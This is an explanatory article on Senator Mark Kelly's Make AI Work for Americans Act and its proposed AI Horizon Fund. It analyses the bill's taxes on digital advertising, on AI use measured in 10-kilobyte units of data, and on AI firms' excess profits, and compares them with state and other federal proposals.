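# The AI Horizon Fund in Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, and the technology taxes that would pay for it

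## What is the AI Horizon Fund, and where did the idea come from?

The AI Horizon Fund is a proposed federal account that would support American workers, jobseekers and communities as artificial intelligence changes the economy. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed it in the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he introduced on 24 September 2026. According to *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), in the congressional newspaper Roll Call, the money would come from three new taxes on the largest technology companies: on digital advertising revenue, on the use of AI, and on the "excess profits" of AI firms. The fund would pay for worker training, paid service jobs that lead into careers, help for small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. Congress has not passed the bill.

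### The budget and tax terms

Kelly's official announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), calls the fund a "dedicated federal trust fund." In the federal budget, a trust fund is an account for earmarked revenue that can be spent only on purposes set by law. Through the Highway Trust Fund, for example, most federal gasoline tax revenue goes to roads and transit. The word "trust" means less here than in private law, where a trustee has to look after money for somebody else. Congress can change a federal trust fund's purposes, or repeal the tax behind it, with an ordinary law. Earmarking also doesn't guarantee enough money. Congress last raised the gasoline tax in 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly added general revenue to the highway fund.

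An appropriation is a law that authorizes spending money from the Treasury. Kelly's bill includes a $30 billion appropriation to get the fund started before the taxes come in. The fund would pay that sum back over time, which makes it closer to a loan.

An excise tax, such as the gasoline tax, falls on a particular good, service or activity rather than on income in general. Congressman Jake Auchincloss' *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025) describes a House bill that would place a 50 percent excise tax on digital advertising revenue above $2.5 billion and earmark the money for tutoring, vocational schools and local journalism. A hypothetical company with $10 billion of such revenue would pay the tax on $7.5 billion and owe $3.75 billion, whether or not it made a profit that year.

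A tax base is the quantity a tax rate applies to. In Auchincloss's bill, it is advertising revenue over the threshold. Kelly's three taxes each have a different base (revenue, data or profit). The choice of base determines who pays, since a company with large sales and no profit can owe a lot under a revenue tax but nothing under a profits tax.

"Tax base" can also mean all the income and activity that a government taxes, and AI could shrink the tax base in that wider sense. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor. If AI moves income from wages to the owners of capital, revenue falls, because current law taxes capital more lightly. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, acknowledges that the size of the effect is uncertain, but he sees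 a real risk that the economy grows while the tax base that supports public services shrinks. This reason for taxing AI is separate from the one Kelly stresses, and it would hold even if displaced workers needed no special help.

The last term, tax incidence, refers to who ends up bearing a tax once prices, wages and profits have adjusted, which is often someone other than the company that sends the payment. Suppose an AI company owes $1 of tax on some piece of work and raises its price by 60 cents. If its sales don't fall, its customers bear 60 percent of the tax and its owners bear the rest. One of the bill's supporters, the technologist Jason Goldman, says in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that it is "paid for by the industry." He is right that the industry would make the payments, but whether it would also bear the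 cost depends on how much of the taxes it could pass on.

### The 2025 roadmap

Kelly first proposed the fund in "AI for America," a policy paper he released on 17 September 2025, a year before the bill. His announcement, *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap to Make AI Work* (2025), opened with a forecast that there could be 12 million job transitions by 2030, as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. It also forecast that data centers' power consumption could more than double by then, to as much as 12 percent of national electricity demand on some estimates. The fund was supposed to deal with both problems. *Sen. Kelly Unveils "AI for America" Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin, listed the fund's purposes as workforce development, better energy and technology infrastructure, and the responsible deployment of AI, and said the leading AI companies would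 pay for it.

How companies would pay was an open question. The Huffington Post, in coverage Kelly's office collected in *In the News*, listed the options he had floated: a tax on large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land, a tax on profits from AI-powered advertising tools, or a tax on "AI-based revenue windfalls." The first would in effect tax data center operators, while the second would fall on a handful of advertising platforms.

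News reports differed on who would pay. Punchbowl News wrote that Kelly wanted contributions from major AI developers and from firms that deploy the technology. Sherwood News reported that only the top "frontier" companies, those that build the most advanced models, would pay. The Arizona Republic described a new tax on AI company revenues.

The Huffington Post reported that the fund would sit outside Congress's normal appropriations process. That could keep a two-year training program from losing its funding partway through, since Congress has to renew ordinary appropriations every year. It would also give Congress fewer chances to redirect the money if the programs didn't work.

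Early critics questioned the premise that there were large AI profits to share. Puck News noted that few big technology companies, apart from chipmakers such as Nvidia, were making money from AI at the time. The Arizona columnist Robert Robb, in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*, called the premise "at least premature." He added that Kelly had not specified a mechanism, and that any mechanism would amount to an additional tax on AI developers. Robb also doubted that the disruption would come quickly, because he expected other companies to spend a while exploring what AI could do for them before they reorganized around it. He thought it was unclear how much AI would displace their workers and how much it would make them more productive.

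A year later, the point about profits still partly held. Ramzanali wrote in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. But Ramzanali wrote in the same paper that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were making large profits from selling the infrastructure for AI and from products that distribute it. Much of the profit available to tax was therefore at companies other than the specialist model developers, and a fund that relied on those developers' profits alone would have started with no money.

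Kelly told Punchbowl that he had felt "we were lacking a real plan." Axios wrote that Kelly's plan had no clear path to becoming law any time soon.

### From roadmap to bill

The next bill to come out of the roadmap contained no taxes. On 10 June 2026, Kelly and two Indiana Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act (S. 4742). The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would modernize federal labor market surveys so that policymakers can measure how AI is affecting employment. Kelly's announcement, *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, says the bill builds on the roadmap. Kelly has found fewer partners for taxing companies to pay for those effects.

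In the first half of 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress, and treated Kelly's proposed contribution from AI firms as a suggestion. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill before Kelly did, in June, according to Roll Call. It would impose a one-time tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with yearly sales above $200 million, giving the government a 50 percent stake and the public dividends. Kelly's approach would instead impose recurring taxes on revenue, use and profit, without giving the government a stake.

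Kelly announced his own bill in a Senate floor speech on Tuesday 22 September 2026. Blog for Arizona, a politics site with a declared liberal viewpoint, printed long extracts in *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for...* (2026). Kelly, a former astronaut, compared the moment to flying the Space Shuttle, where a crew has to act when the alarms go off. He accused President Trump of dismissing Americans' fears of AI as a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson of putting the matter off until after a seven-week recess. He said companies would not help "out of the goodness of their hearts" and were getting rich from a technology "trained on the wealth of humanity's research, knowledge, and work." His bill would make them give some of that wealth back.

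This argument differs somewhat from the one for the roadmap, which relied on the burdens AI places on workers and the power grid. Here the public has a claim because its knowledge went into the product. That is a decent argument for charging companies that train AI models, but it needs at least one more step to justify taxing advertising revenue, since a company can sell many online ads without training a model.

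Local coverage, such as O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, for the Arizona broadcaster KTAR, presented the announcement as a regulatory plan. The speech did complain about the lack of regulation. But the bill that Kelly introduced two days later, as Roll Call described it, is mainly a matter of taxing and spending. Set beside the roadmap, it had become a good deal more definite:

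| | Roadmap, September 2025 | Bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Leading AI companies; in one account, also firms that deploy AI | The largest technology companies |
| What the charge would fall on | Options: use of power, water and land; profits from AI advertising tools; AI revenue windfalls | Digital advertising revenue; AI use, measured by the data generated; excess profits of AI firms |
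| What the money would buy | Training and support for workers; energy and technology infrastructure; responsible deployment of AI | Paid service-to-career jobs; small-business programs; unemployment benefits |
| Unemployment benefits | A "more generous" system | At least 75 percent of the previous wage for 26 weeks |

Two of the three taxes developed from earlier ideas. The tax on "revenue windfalls" proposed in 2025 became a tax on excess profits. The tax on profits from AI advertising tools became a tax on digital advertising revenue, a much larger base because revenue is counted before costs are subtracted. Kelly dropped the charge on power, water and land and added a tax on AI use. In Ramzanali's catalog, which sorts 34 options into six groups, the dropped charge belongs with the data center taxes, and all three of Kelly's taxes fall in or near the group called "AI company and product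 taxes."

The planned spending narrowed along with the taxes. Roll Call describes clean energy and the grid as part of Kelly's broader plan, but doesn't list them among the fund's uses. Dropping them together with the charge on electricity and water makes some sense, because that charge would have been a natural way to pay for repairing what data centers do to local infrastructure and fits a fund for workers less well. The bill would also put the fund under a council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development.

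The bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. The tax commentator Andrew Leahey (2026) counted this among the bill's "odd choices." The definition is the clearest sign that the bill was drafted in more detail than the options floated in 2025, which offered no definition that a tax agency could try to apply or a company could dispute.

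### Where the bill stands

The bill had no co-sponsors when Roll Call reported on it on 25 September 2026, the day after its introduction. Sanders's bill had none either. The Roll Call report doesn't give a bill number or name a committee. Senate bills that create taxes normally go to the Committee on Finance, which would usually have to take this one up before it could reach the floor.

Targeted News Service, which sells news briefs on congressional documents, reported on 13 October that the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research arm of Congress, had analyzed the legislation. The analysis is only weak evidence that the bill is making progress, because the research service's staff routinely summarize introduced bills, including the many that never advance.

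Political conditions were not encouraging for Kelly's bill. A week before his speech, Stanciuc (2026) reviewed the AI bills of Senators Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, published in The Next Web, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Those bills concern safety, on which members of both parties had put forward proposals. Kelly's bill would also impose new taxes, and it would need the signature of a president whose White House, by Kelly's account, was lobbying against AI regulation.

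The Constitution also requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. Senators usually meet this requirement by attaching their text to a bill that the House has already passed, so Kelly's taxes would probably have to be part of a House bill or a larger tax package.

The bill also has little time left, because the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Kelly's Senate term runs until January 2029, so he could reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, with the same taxes or different ones. It would get a new number and start over in committee.

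## Who would pay the digital advertising tax?

The digital advertising tax would fall on revenue that the largest technology companies earn from online ads. No figures are available for its rate or for the revenue threshold above which a company would owe it. Published accounts of the bill also don't define digital advertising or explain how a global company would separate its American revenue from the rest. The bill itself is probably more detailed. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in an endorsement that Senator Mark Kelly published.

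A digital advertising tax on the largest technology companies would almost certainly reach Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. Alphabet, which owns Google and YouTube, earned about $295 billion from advertising worldwide in 2025. Meta earned about $196 billion and Amazon about $69 billion. Microsoft earned much less, about $14 billion from search and news advertising in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025.

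This group differs somewhat from the one people have in mind when they talk about AI companies. In her report on Kelly's speech, O'Sullivan gave Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta as examples of "Big Tech." That list leaves out Amazon, the third-largest seller of online ads, and includes Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that it would keep ads out of its Claude chatbot. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT the same month, so it could owe the tax if that business grows large enough.

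How much each company owed would depend heavily on how the law defined advertising revenue. Google places ads on other companies' websites and gives those companies most of the money advertisers pay. A tax on gross revenue would apply to all of that money, while a tax on net revenue would apply only to the part Google keeps. Amazon sells merchants better positions in its search results and also charges them commission on their sales. If only the fees for better positions counted as advertising revenue, Amazon could reduce its tax by lowering those fees and raising its commission.

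The rule for assigning revenue to the United States matters as much. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Fiedler, Abney, Inglis propose taxation of digital advertisements sold by mega-corporations* (2025) describes a state bill that would tax ads at 5 percent based on where people view them, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by relocating. The alternative is to assign revenue by the advertiser's billing address. Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, although China blocks Facebook and the ads ran elsewhere. A billing-address rule would miss the part of that revenue that came from ads shown to Americans.

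### Why a bill about AI taxes advertising

The simplest reason to tax digital advertising companies is that they have money now, while several leading AI developers are losing money. The advertising companies also pay little income tax. Ramzanali cites effective federal income tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21 percent. These rates are low partly because companies can quickly deduct what they spend on data centers. A tax on revenue ignores deductions, so a company couldn't reduce it by building more data centers.

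Google and Meta use machine learning to predict which ad a person will respond to and to set bids, and both now sell tools that generate ad text and images. Better predictions make each ad worth more to the advertiser, so some of the profit from AI is reported as advertising revenue. Kelly presumably had this in mind in 2025 when he suggested taxing profits from AI-powered ad tools.

The bill would tax advertising revenue as a whole, and it's hard to say how much of that revenue is due to AI. Google already made a great deal of money from search ads before chatbots became popular. A platform that used no AI would owe the same tax as one with the same ad revenue that used AI for everything. Nvidia has profited from AI more than almost any other company, but it would owe nothing under this part of the bill because it sells chips rather than ads.

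The headline of Leahey's column was about the bill's struggle to link technology with economic harms, and that link looks weakest for the digital advertising tax. A company can replace a call center worker with a chatbot without raising anyone's advertising revenue. Advertising revenue could even fall when more people need unemployment benefits, because companies cut their advertising in recessions.

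Other supporters of advertising taxes give reasons that fit the tax base better and don't depend on AI. Congressman Jake Auchincloss blames social media for damaging children's attention spans and local newspapers, and cites Harvard research finding that users under 18 generated nearly $11 billion of ad revenue on six platforms in 2022. Someone who accepts his account of the harm has a reason to tax ads in particular. ITEP, a research group that studies tax fairness, argues in *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* that states should tax advertising because, like taxing things people buy directly, it is a broad and reasonably fair way to pay for public services.

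Another argument for taxing digital advertising is that people give companies their data in exchange for free online services. *Shearing The Sheep* (2024), a report from the technology law institute UCLA ITLP, includes "data barter" taxes among its options, with advertising revenue as a rough measure of what the data is worth. This argument is closer to Kelly's complaint that companies got rich from the public's knowledge, but the browsing history that helps Meta choose an ad is mostly different from the books and web pages that developers use to train a chatbot.

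Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that the debate has jumped to "which tax?" before settling more basic questions. That seems to be the problem here. If the purpose is to charge for the harm AI does to workers, an advertising tax is a poor fit, because ad revenue doesn't measure that harm. Advertising is reasonable to tax if the purpose is to collect from rich companies that are doing well out of AI, although the tax would then be mostly a tax on large ad sellers.

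### Maryland's tax and its court cases

Maryland passed the country's first digital advertising tax in 2021, over the governor's veto, and has applied it to revenue earned since January 2022. The money goes to public schools. The rate depends on a company's total revenue worldwide, from all its businesses:

| Company's worldwide revenue | Rate on its Maryland digital ad revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5 percent |
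| Over $1 billion, to $5 billion | 5 percent |
| Over $5 billion, to $15 billion | 7.5 percent |
| Over $15 billion | 10 percent |

Each rate applies to all of the company's Maryland ad revenue, so the tax jumps at every boundary. A company with $200 million in Maryland ad revenue owes $15 million if its worldwide revenue is exactly $15 billion, and $20 million if its worldwide revenue is one dollar more. The state determines the Maryland share of a national campaign by comparing the number of devices that received the ads in Maryland with the number that received them anywhere.

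State analysts expected Maryland's digital advertising tax to raise as much as $250 million a year. Pennsylvania House Democrats, who were citing Maryland as a success, said in June 2025 that the tax had raised over $170 million in total. If that figure covers the first three years, the average was about $57 million a year, less than a quarter of the top forecast. Early revenue estimates for a federal version probably warrant caution.

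Companies sued Maryland over the tax almost at once. They argue that it violates the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that forbids states to discriminate against electronic commerce, because Maryland taxes online ads but not comparable ads on billboards or in print. Maryland answers that an ad chosen for one particular viewer isn't comparable to a billboard. The companies also argued that the tax burdens interstate commerce, because the rate rises with business done outside Maryland, and that it violates the First Amendment.

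A county judge agreed with the companies in October 2022 and struck down the tax. Maryland's Supreme Court threw out that decision in May 2023 without ruling on whether the tax was legal, because the companies had skipped the state's tax appeals process and had to start again there.

Challengers won on a narrower point in a separate federal case. Maryland had allowed companies to raise their prices to cover the tax, but not to pass it on through a separate fee or line on the customer's bill. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that this ban violated the First Amendment because it stopped companies from telling customers whom to blame for a higher price. The ruling left the tax in force.

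Most of these legal objections would not apply to a federal tax. The Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts state and local governments, and Congress could change it. The commerce argument also applies only to states, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

The First Amendment does bind Congress. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax of 2 percent on the advertising receipts of newspapers with large circulations, and in 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few newspapers. A federal tax with a very high threshold would also fall on a few companies that distribute speech. But in 1991 the Court allowed Arkansas to tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax was broad and did not depend on what the channels showed. Kelly's tax would be easier to defend if its threshold depended only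 on size, and harder if it exempted some kinds of content. Copying Maryland's ban on showing the tax on bills would invite a similar lawsuit.

Other states have taxed advertising despite the litigation. Washington extended its sales tax to advertising services in October 2025, and a 2026 Illinois law taxes targeted ads at 10 percent for businesses with more than $1 million in annual receipts from them (PPC Land, *Illinois passes 10% targeted ad tax and social media fees*). Staats (2026), who leads a taxpayers' association and testified against the Illinois taxes, asks in *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age* whether they will hold up. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a seller could owe both state and federal tax on the same ad.

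### The Auchincloss bill and how a threshold works

The bill that Auchincloss introduced in December 2025 would tax a company's digital ad revenue above $2.5 billion at 50%. PRIA's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act*, a summary on a website that tracks legislation, adds that whether a company owed the tax would depend on its American ad receipts in the previous year. The Treasury could penalize platforms that try to evade the tax by promoting VPNs, which hide a user's location. Tutoring, vocational education and local journalism would each get a third of the money. The bill has two co-sponsors, both Democrats.

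Unlike Maryland's tax, this one would apply only to revenue above the threshold, so a company that went over by $1 million would owe $500,000. The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Advertising Tax Act* (2026), a bill separate from the Illinois law above, would charge 10 percent on all of a company's digital ad revenue in the state once the total exceeded $150 million. A company with exactly $150 million would owe nothing, while one with $151 million would owe $15.1 million and end up worse off for having earned the extra $1 million.

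For three imaginary companies, with American ad revenue chosen only for illustration, the Auchincloss tax would come to:

| American ad revenue (assumed) | Amount above $2.5 billion | Tax owed | Tax as a share of ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | 8.3 percent |
| $20 billion | $17.5 billion | $8.75 billion | 43.8 percent |
| $100 billion | $97.5 billion | $48.75 billion | 48.8 percent |

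These taxes are enormous compared with Maryland's. Meta's operating profit in 2025 was about 41 percent of its revenue. A company with that margin on its ads would lose money in the second and third rows unless it raised its prices or cut its costs. Nothing suggests that Kelly's rate is anywhere near 50 percent, but the example shows why the rate matters so much to who ends up paying.

### Who would bear the cost

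Who would bear a digital advertising tax depends partly on what an extra ad costs the seller. VATupdate (2024), a tax news site, said that businesses placing ads would bear a proposed 7.25 percent tax in California and pass some of the cost on to consumers. Opponents of these taxes often say this, but it isn't obviously true.

A platform that can show one more ad at no cost already charges whatever price brings in the most revenue. If the government takes 5 percent of that revenue, the same price still leaves the platform with the most money, because 95 percent of the largest amount is more than 95 percent of any smaller one. A higher price would drive away enough customers to leave the platform with less. The platform's owners would therefore bear the whole tax, much as they would bear a tax on profit.

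Real platforms have costs that rise with each ad, and those costs affect who bears the tax. YouTube pays creators 55 percent of the revenue from ads on their longer videos, so it keeps $45 from a $100 ad, before its other costs. A 5 percent tax on the full $100 would leave it with $40 and give it some reason to raise prices or show fewer ads. A 50 percent tax would take $50, more than the $45 YouTube had kept. It would have to charge advertisers more, pay creators less or stop showing the ad. Creators could therefore bear part of a tax aimed at Google. A tax on net revenue would avoid most of this problem.

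Other countries have tried something similar. A digital services tax is a tax on the revenue that large online companies earn from users in a country, and it often covers advertising. After several governments introduced one, Google began adding a fee to advertisers' bills, in November 2020 or May 2021 depending on the country:

| Country | Tax rate when Google's fee began | Google's fee |
|---|---|---|
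| Austria | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| United Kingdom | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| France | 3 percent | 2 percent |
| Spain | 3 percent | 2 percent |
| Turkey | 7.5 percent | 5 percent |

Advertisers nominally paid the whole tax in Austria and Britain and about two-thirds of it elsewhere. Amazon similarly raised the fees it charges merchants in France by 3 percent in 2019, citing the tax.

The fees on advertisers' invoices probably overstate what advertisers lost. Google sells most of its ads by auction and adds the fee afterwards. An advertiser who is willing to spend £100 to reach some group of customers, and who expects a 2 percent fee, can bid about £98. If everyone does this, the auction price falls and Google bears the cost, even though the fee is still on the invoice. Some advertisers surely don't adjust their bids, or don't adjust them fully. So the fees are good evidence that Google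 tried to pass on the tax but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

A forecast from before the French tax took effect was much more pessimistic. In 2019, the consultancy Deloitte Taj estimated that consumers would bear 55 percent of the tax, businesses that use the platforms 40 percent, and the large digital companies only 5 percent. A technology industry group commissioned the study, which used a model to predict the tax's effects rather than measuring prices.

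The foreign taxes were also small, and a large one might work differently. To recover a 5 percent tax in full, a seller has to raise its price by a little over 5 percent. With a rate that low, as in Europe, Google and Meta could add a fee to the bill and expect to keep most of their customers. To recover a 50 percent tax, a seller has to double its price, because it keeps only half of what it charges. Few advertisers would accept that when smaller platforms below the threshold could sell them ads tax-free. A high threshold would therefore probably limit how much of the tax Google and Meta could pass on, although advertisers who depend on search ads would have fewer alternatives.

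The US government has mostly treated foreign digital services taxes as an attack on American companies. Bloomberg Government's *‘Revenge Tax’* (2025) reported that the House had passed a tax bill with higher rates for investors from countries that impose these taxes, including France and Britain. Congress dropped that provision before the bill became law. A federal digital advertising tax would fall on many of the same companies and would make it harder for the United States to keep objecting to other countries' taxes.

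## How would the tax on AI use be measured?

The tax on AI use would be based on the amount of data rather than the amount of money, just as the federal gasoline tax is 18.4 cents a gallon whatever the gallon sells for. Roll Call describes the tax base as "generated data," and the bill measures it in units of 10 kilobytes, a choice Leahey singled out for criticism. A kilobyte is 1,000 bytes, and one byte can store a letter of English text. No figures are available for the tax per unit or for how large a company would have to be to owe it.

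A company would presumably add up the data its AI generated in a year, divide by 10 kilobytes and multiply by the price per unit. At a hypothetical price of one cent per unit, a company whose AI generated a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes), or 100 billion units, would owe $1 billion.

The tax would apply when AI generates data. A chatbot writing an answer clearly qualifies, but other cases depend on how the law defines AI. For example, a streaming service can use machine learning to sharpen a film during streaming, and a two-hour film might take up 5 gigabytes, or 500,000 units. A bank's model that decides whether to block a payment produces only a score a few bytes long.

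It can also be hard to say who generated the data. Suppose a law firm uses a start-up's software, and the start-up pays Amazon for access to Anthropic's Claude, which runs in Amazon's data center. Anthropic made the model, Amazon ran it and the start-up sold the result. Lawmakers would have to choose one of them to tax or tax the same data more than once. If they chose the start-up, the data would go untaxed, because the start-up is probably too small to owe anything.

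### What counts toward the 10 kilobytes

"Generated data" suggests that only a model's output counts, but the bill's phrase "computational processing" fits both the text a model reads and the text it writes. Many recent models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers normally charge the same price for this reasoning as for the answer, though users see only a summary of it or none of it. A tax agency could reasonably count the reasoning as data the model generated, and the company could reasonably object that it never delivered that data to anyone. Published accounts of the bill don't make clear which text would be taxed.

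The choice makes an enormous difference for some tasks. At about four bytes per token, a rough figure for English, one unit is some 2,500 tokens, or 1,900 words. With file sizes assumed for illustration, and a request of one kilobyte in each case, five tasks would come to:

| Task | Units if only the final output counts | Units if hidden reasoning counts too | Units if inputs also count |
|---|---|---|---|
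| A 1,900-word memo | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| A one-line answer after 50,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.008 | 20 | 20.1 |
| A one-page summary of a 300-page contract | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60.3 |
| A 2-megabyte image | 200 | 200 | 200.1 |
| A 50-megabyte video | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000.1 |

The tax on the one-line answer would be about 2,500 times as high if hidden reasoning counted. The tax would also depend on rounding. 125 such answers would count as one unit if a company could add up fractions of a unit over the year, but as 125 units if it had to round each answer up to a whole unit.

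Inputs matter most for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps and usually reread their files and notes at each one. An agent that took 100 steps, reading 50,000 tokens and writing 500 each time, would read 2,000 units and write 20. Developers usually charge much less for text a model has just read, because rereading it takes less computing. A tax that counted every rereading in full would fall very heavily on agents. Some supporters might welcome that, since agents are probably the AI systems most able to take over a whole job.

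Taken literally, "computational processing" could cover far more than inputs and outputs. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read about 100 gigabytes from memory to produce a token (a piece of a word). That is 10 million units, although the same read can serve many users at once. Kelly surely doesn't intend this, but the example shows how much the tax would depend on the definition.

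### Why data is a poor measure of computing or of lost jobs

Leahey had good reason to call the unit odd, because the size of a file is a poor measure of the work that went into processing it. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model laws for states, defines computing power differently in *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, which would bar taxes that single out AI. Its definition covers processing speed, memory, energy consumption and data throughput. Only throughput, the rate at which data moves through a system, has much to do with kilobytes.

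The mismatch makes it very hard to choose a rate. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens of output and 4 cents per image, the 1,900-word memo costs 2.5 cents, and a tax of one cent per unit adds 40 percent. The tax on the image is $2, 50 times its price. Congress could cut the rate until the tax on the image was 10 percent of its price, but the tax on the memo would then be less than a tenth of 1 percent. Separate rates for text, images and video would help, but they would complicate the law.

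The tax on a memo would also be the same whichever model wrote it. If a small model costs 50 cents per million tokens and a large one costs $25, a one-cent tax would be eight times the small model's price for the memo and 16 percent of the large model's. The tax would push customers toward the large model, which uses more computing.

Data is no better as a measure of lost jobs. An AI translation of a 300-page novel comes to about 60 units, less than a third as many as one picture, though a translator might have spent months on the book. If a call center replaces its staff with AI, the AI might speak for three minutes of a six-minute call and say 450 words. At ordinary telephone quality, that much sound takes up 1.44 megabytes, or 144 units. The same words in a text chat come to about a quarter of a unit, so the company would owe more than 500 times as much for replacing a phone agent as for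 replacing a chat agent.

The tax would even depend on the customer's language. In the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter two and a Hindi letter three, so the tax on a memo in Hindi would be considerably higher than on the same memo in English.

### The case for counting bytes

Despite these problems, the 10-kilobyte unit has some advantages. Computers already keep track of file sizes, and bytes can measure text, sound and pictures alike. A tax based on data also covers AI that companies give away, such as the AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results, which a tax on AI sales would miss.

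A byte is also hard to redefine, whereas each developer decides how its models split text into tokens and can change the method at any time. When OpenAI introduced its GPT-4o model in May 2024, a new method cut one sample Hindi sentence from 90 tokens to 31. Under a fixed charge per token, that change would have cut OpenAI's tax on the sentence by about two-thirds for the same text.

Companies could still shrink the files. Ordinary compression software makes English text much smaller, and a phone company can compress speech to an eighth of its usual size. An AI could also send the code for drawing a chart instead of the chart itself, so the user's computer would generate most of the data. The law could require companies to count data before compression, but almost nobody stores video uncompressed, and ten seconds of uncompressed high-definition video takes up nearly 2 gigabytes, or about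 190,000 units.

Economists and officials discussed a similar "bit tax" on internet traffic in the 1990s. In 1999 the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report* suggested a tax of about one cent on every 100 emails, each carrying a 10-kilobyte document. Critics objected that a film contains far more data than a bank transfer worth millions. Hungary's government proposed a charge per gigabyte of internet traffic in 2014 and dropped it within two weeks, after large protests.

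### Token taxes and the Casar bill

Most recent proposals to tax AI use are based on tokens instead. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested to Axios a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. In 2026, the Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Bill Gates has also suggested taxing tokens.

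"Token tax" therefore covers very different taxes. Amodei's is a tax on revenue. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging a "fraction of a cent" without saying what fraction, according to Bloomberg Tax. At $10 per million tokens, a single token costs a thousandth of a cent, so a tax of a tenth of a cent per token would be 100 times the price.

Representatives Greg Casar of Texas, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California introduced a federal token tax on 6 August 2026, seven weeks before Kelly's bill. According to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the bill would tax "artificial intelligence token usage" and create a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to create jobs in fields such as child care and housing. Ro Khanna of California joined as a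 co-sponsor two weeks after the bill's introduction.

Despite that description, the bill sets no fixed charge per token. A company would pay the larger of two amounts, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill. One is 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens its models process. The other is 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, with certain dealings between related companies added in.

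Suppose a company processes tokens worth $10 billion at market prices and sells them all for $10 billion. The token amount is $200 million and the revenue amount is $300 million, so it pays $300 million. If it gives half the tokens away and earns only $5 billion, the revenue amount falls to $150 million and it pays the $200 million token amount instead. The token amount applies once revenue falls below two-thirds of what the tokens are worth, so it works as a minimum tax on companies that give AI away or sell it cheaply.

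Casar told the New York Times that he used two measures to stop companies from gaming the system by quickly changing definitions, according to an excerpt of the interview in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. Using market value probably does more to prevent this than the second measure does. If a developer made its tokens twice as long and charged twice as much for each, it would process half as many, but their total value and the tax would stay the same. Fair market value is hard to determine for tokens that a company never sells, such as those it uses in its own products, so the Treasury would have to write rules for valuing them.

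According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), the tax would apply to companies that develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT) or sell access to one. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Amazon, which sells access to it, could therefore both owe tax on the same use. PRIA also lists companies that modify such models, and notes exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law.

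Both rates would rise with unemployment. The 2 and 3 percent rates would apply while the U-4 unemployment rate, a federal measure that includes people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5 percent. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the increase would let the jobs program grow as the need for jobs grows. But U-4 rises in any recession, even one AI didn't cause. After a banking crisis, for example, AI companies would face a higher tax just as their customers were cutting back. Published accounts of Kelly's bill don't mention a link between tax rates and unemployment.

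### Falling prices

A fixed tax on data becomes larger relative to the price of AI as AI gets cheaper. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output for GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 it charged 60 cents for the same amount of output from GPT-4o mini, which could do many of the same tasks. A tax of one cent per 10 kilobytes would have equaled about 7 percent of the price of GPT-4's output and nearly seven times the price of GPT-4o mini's.

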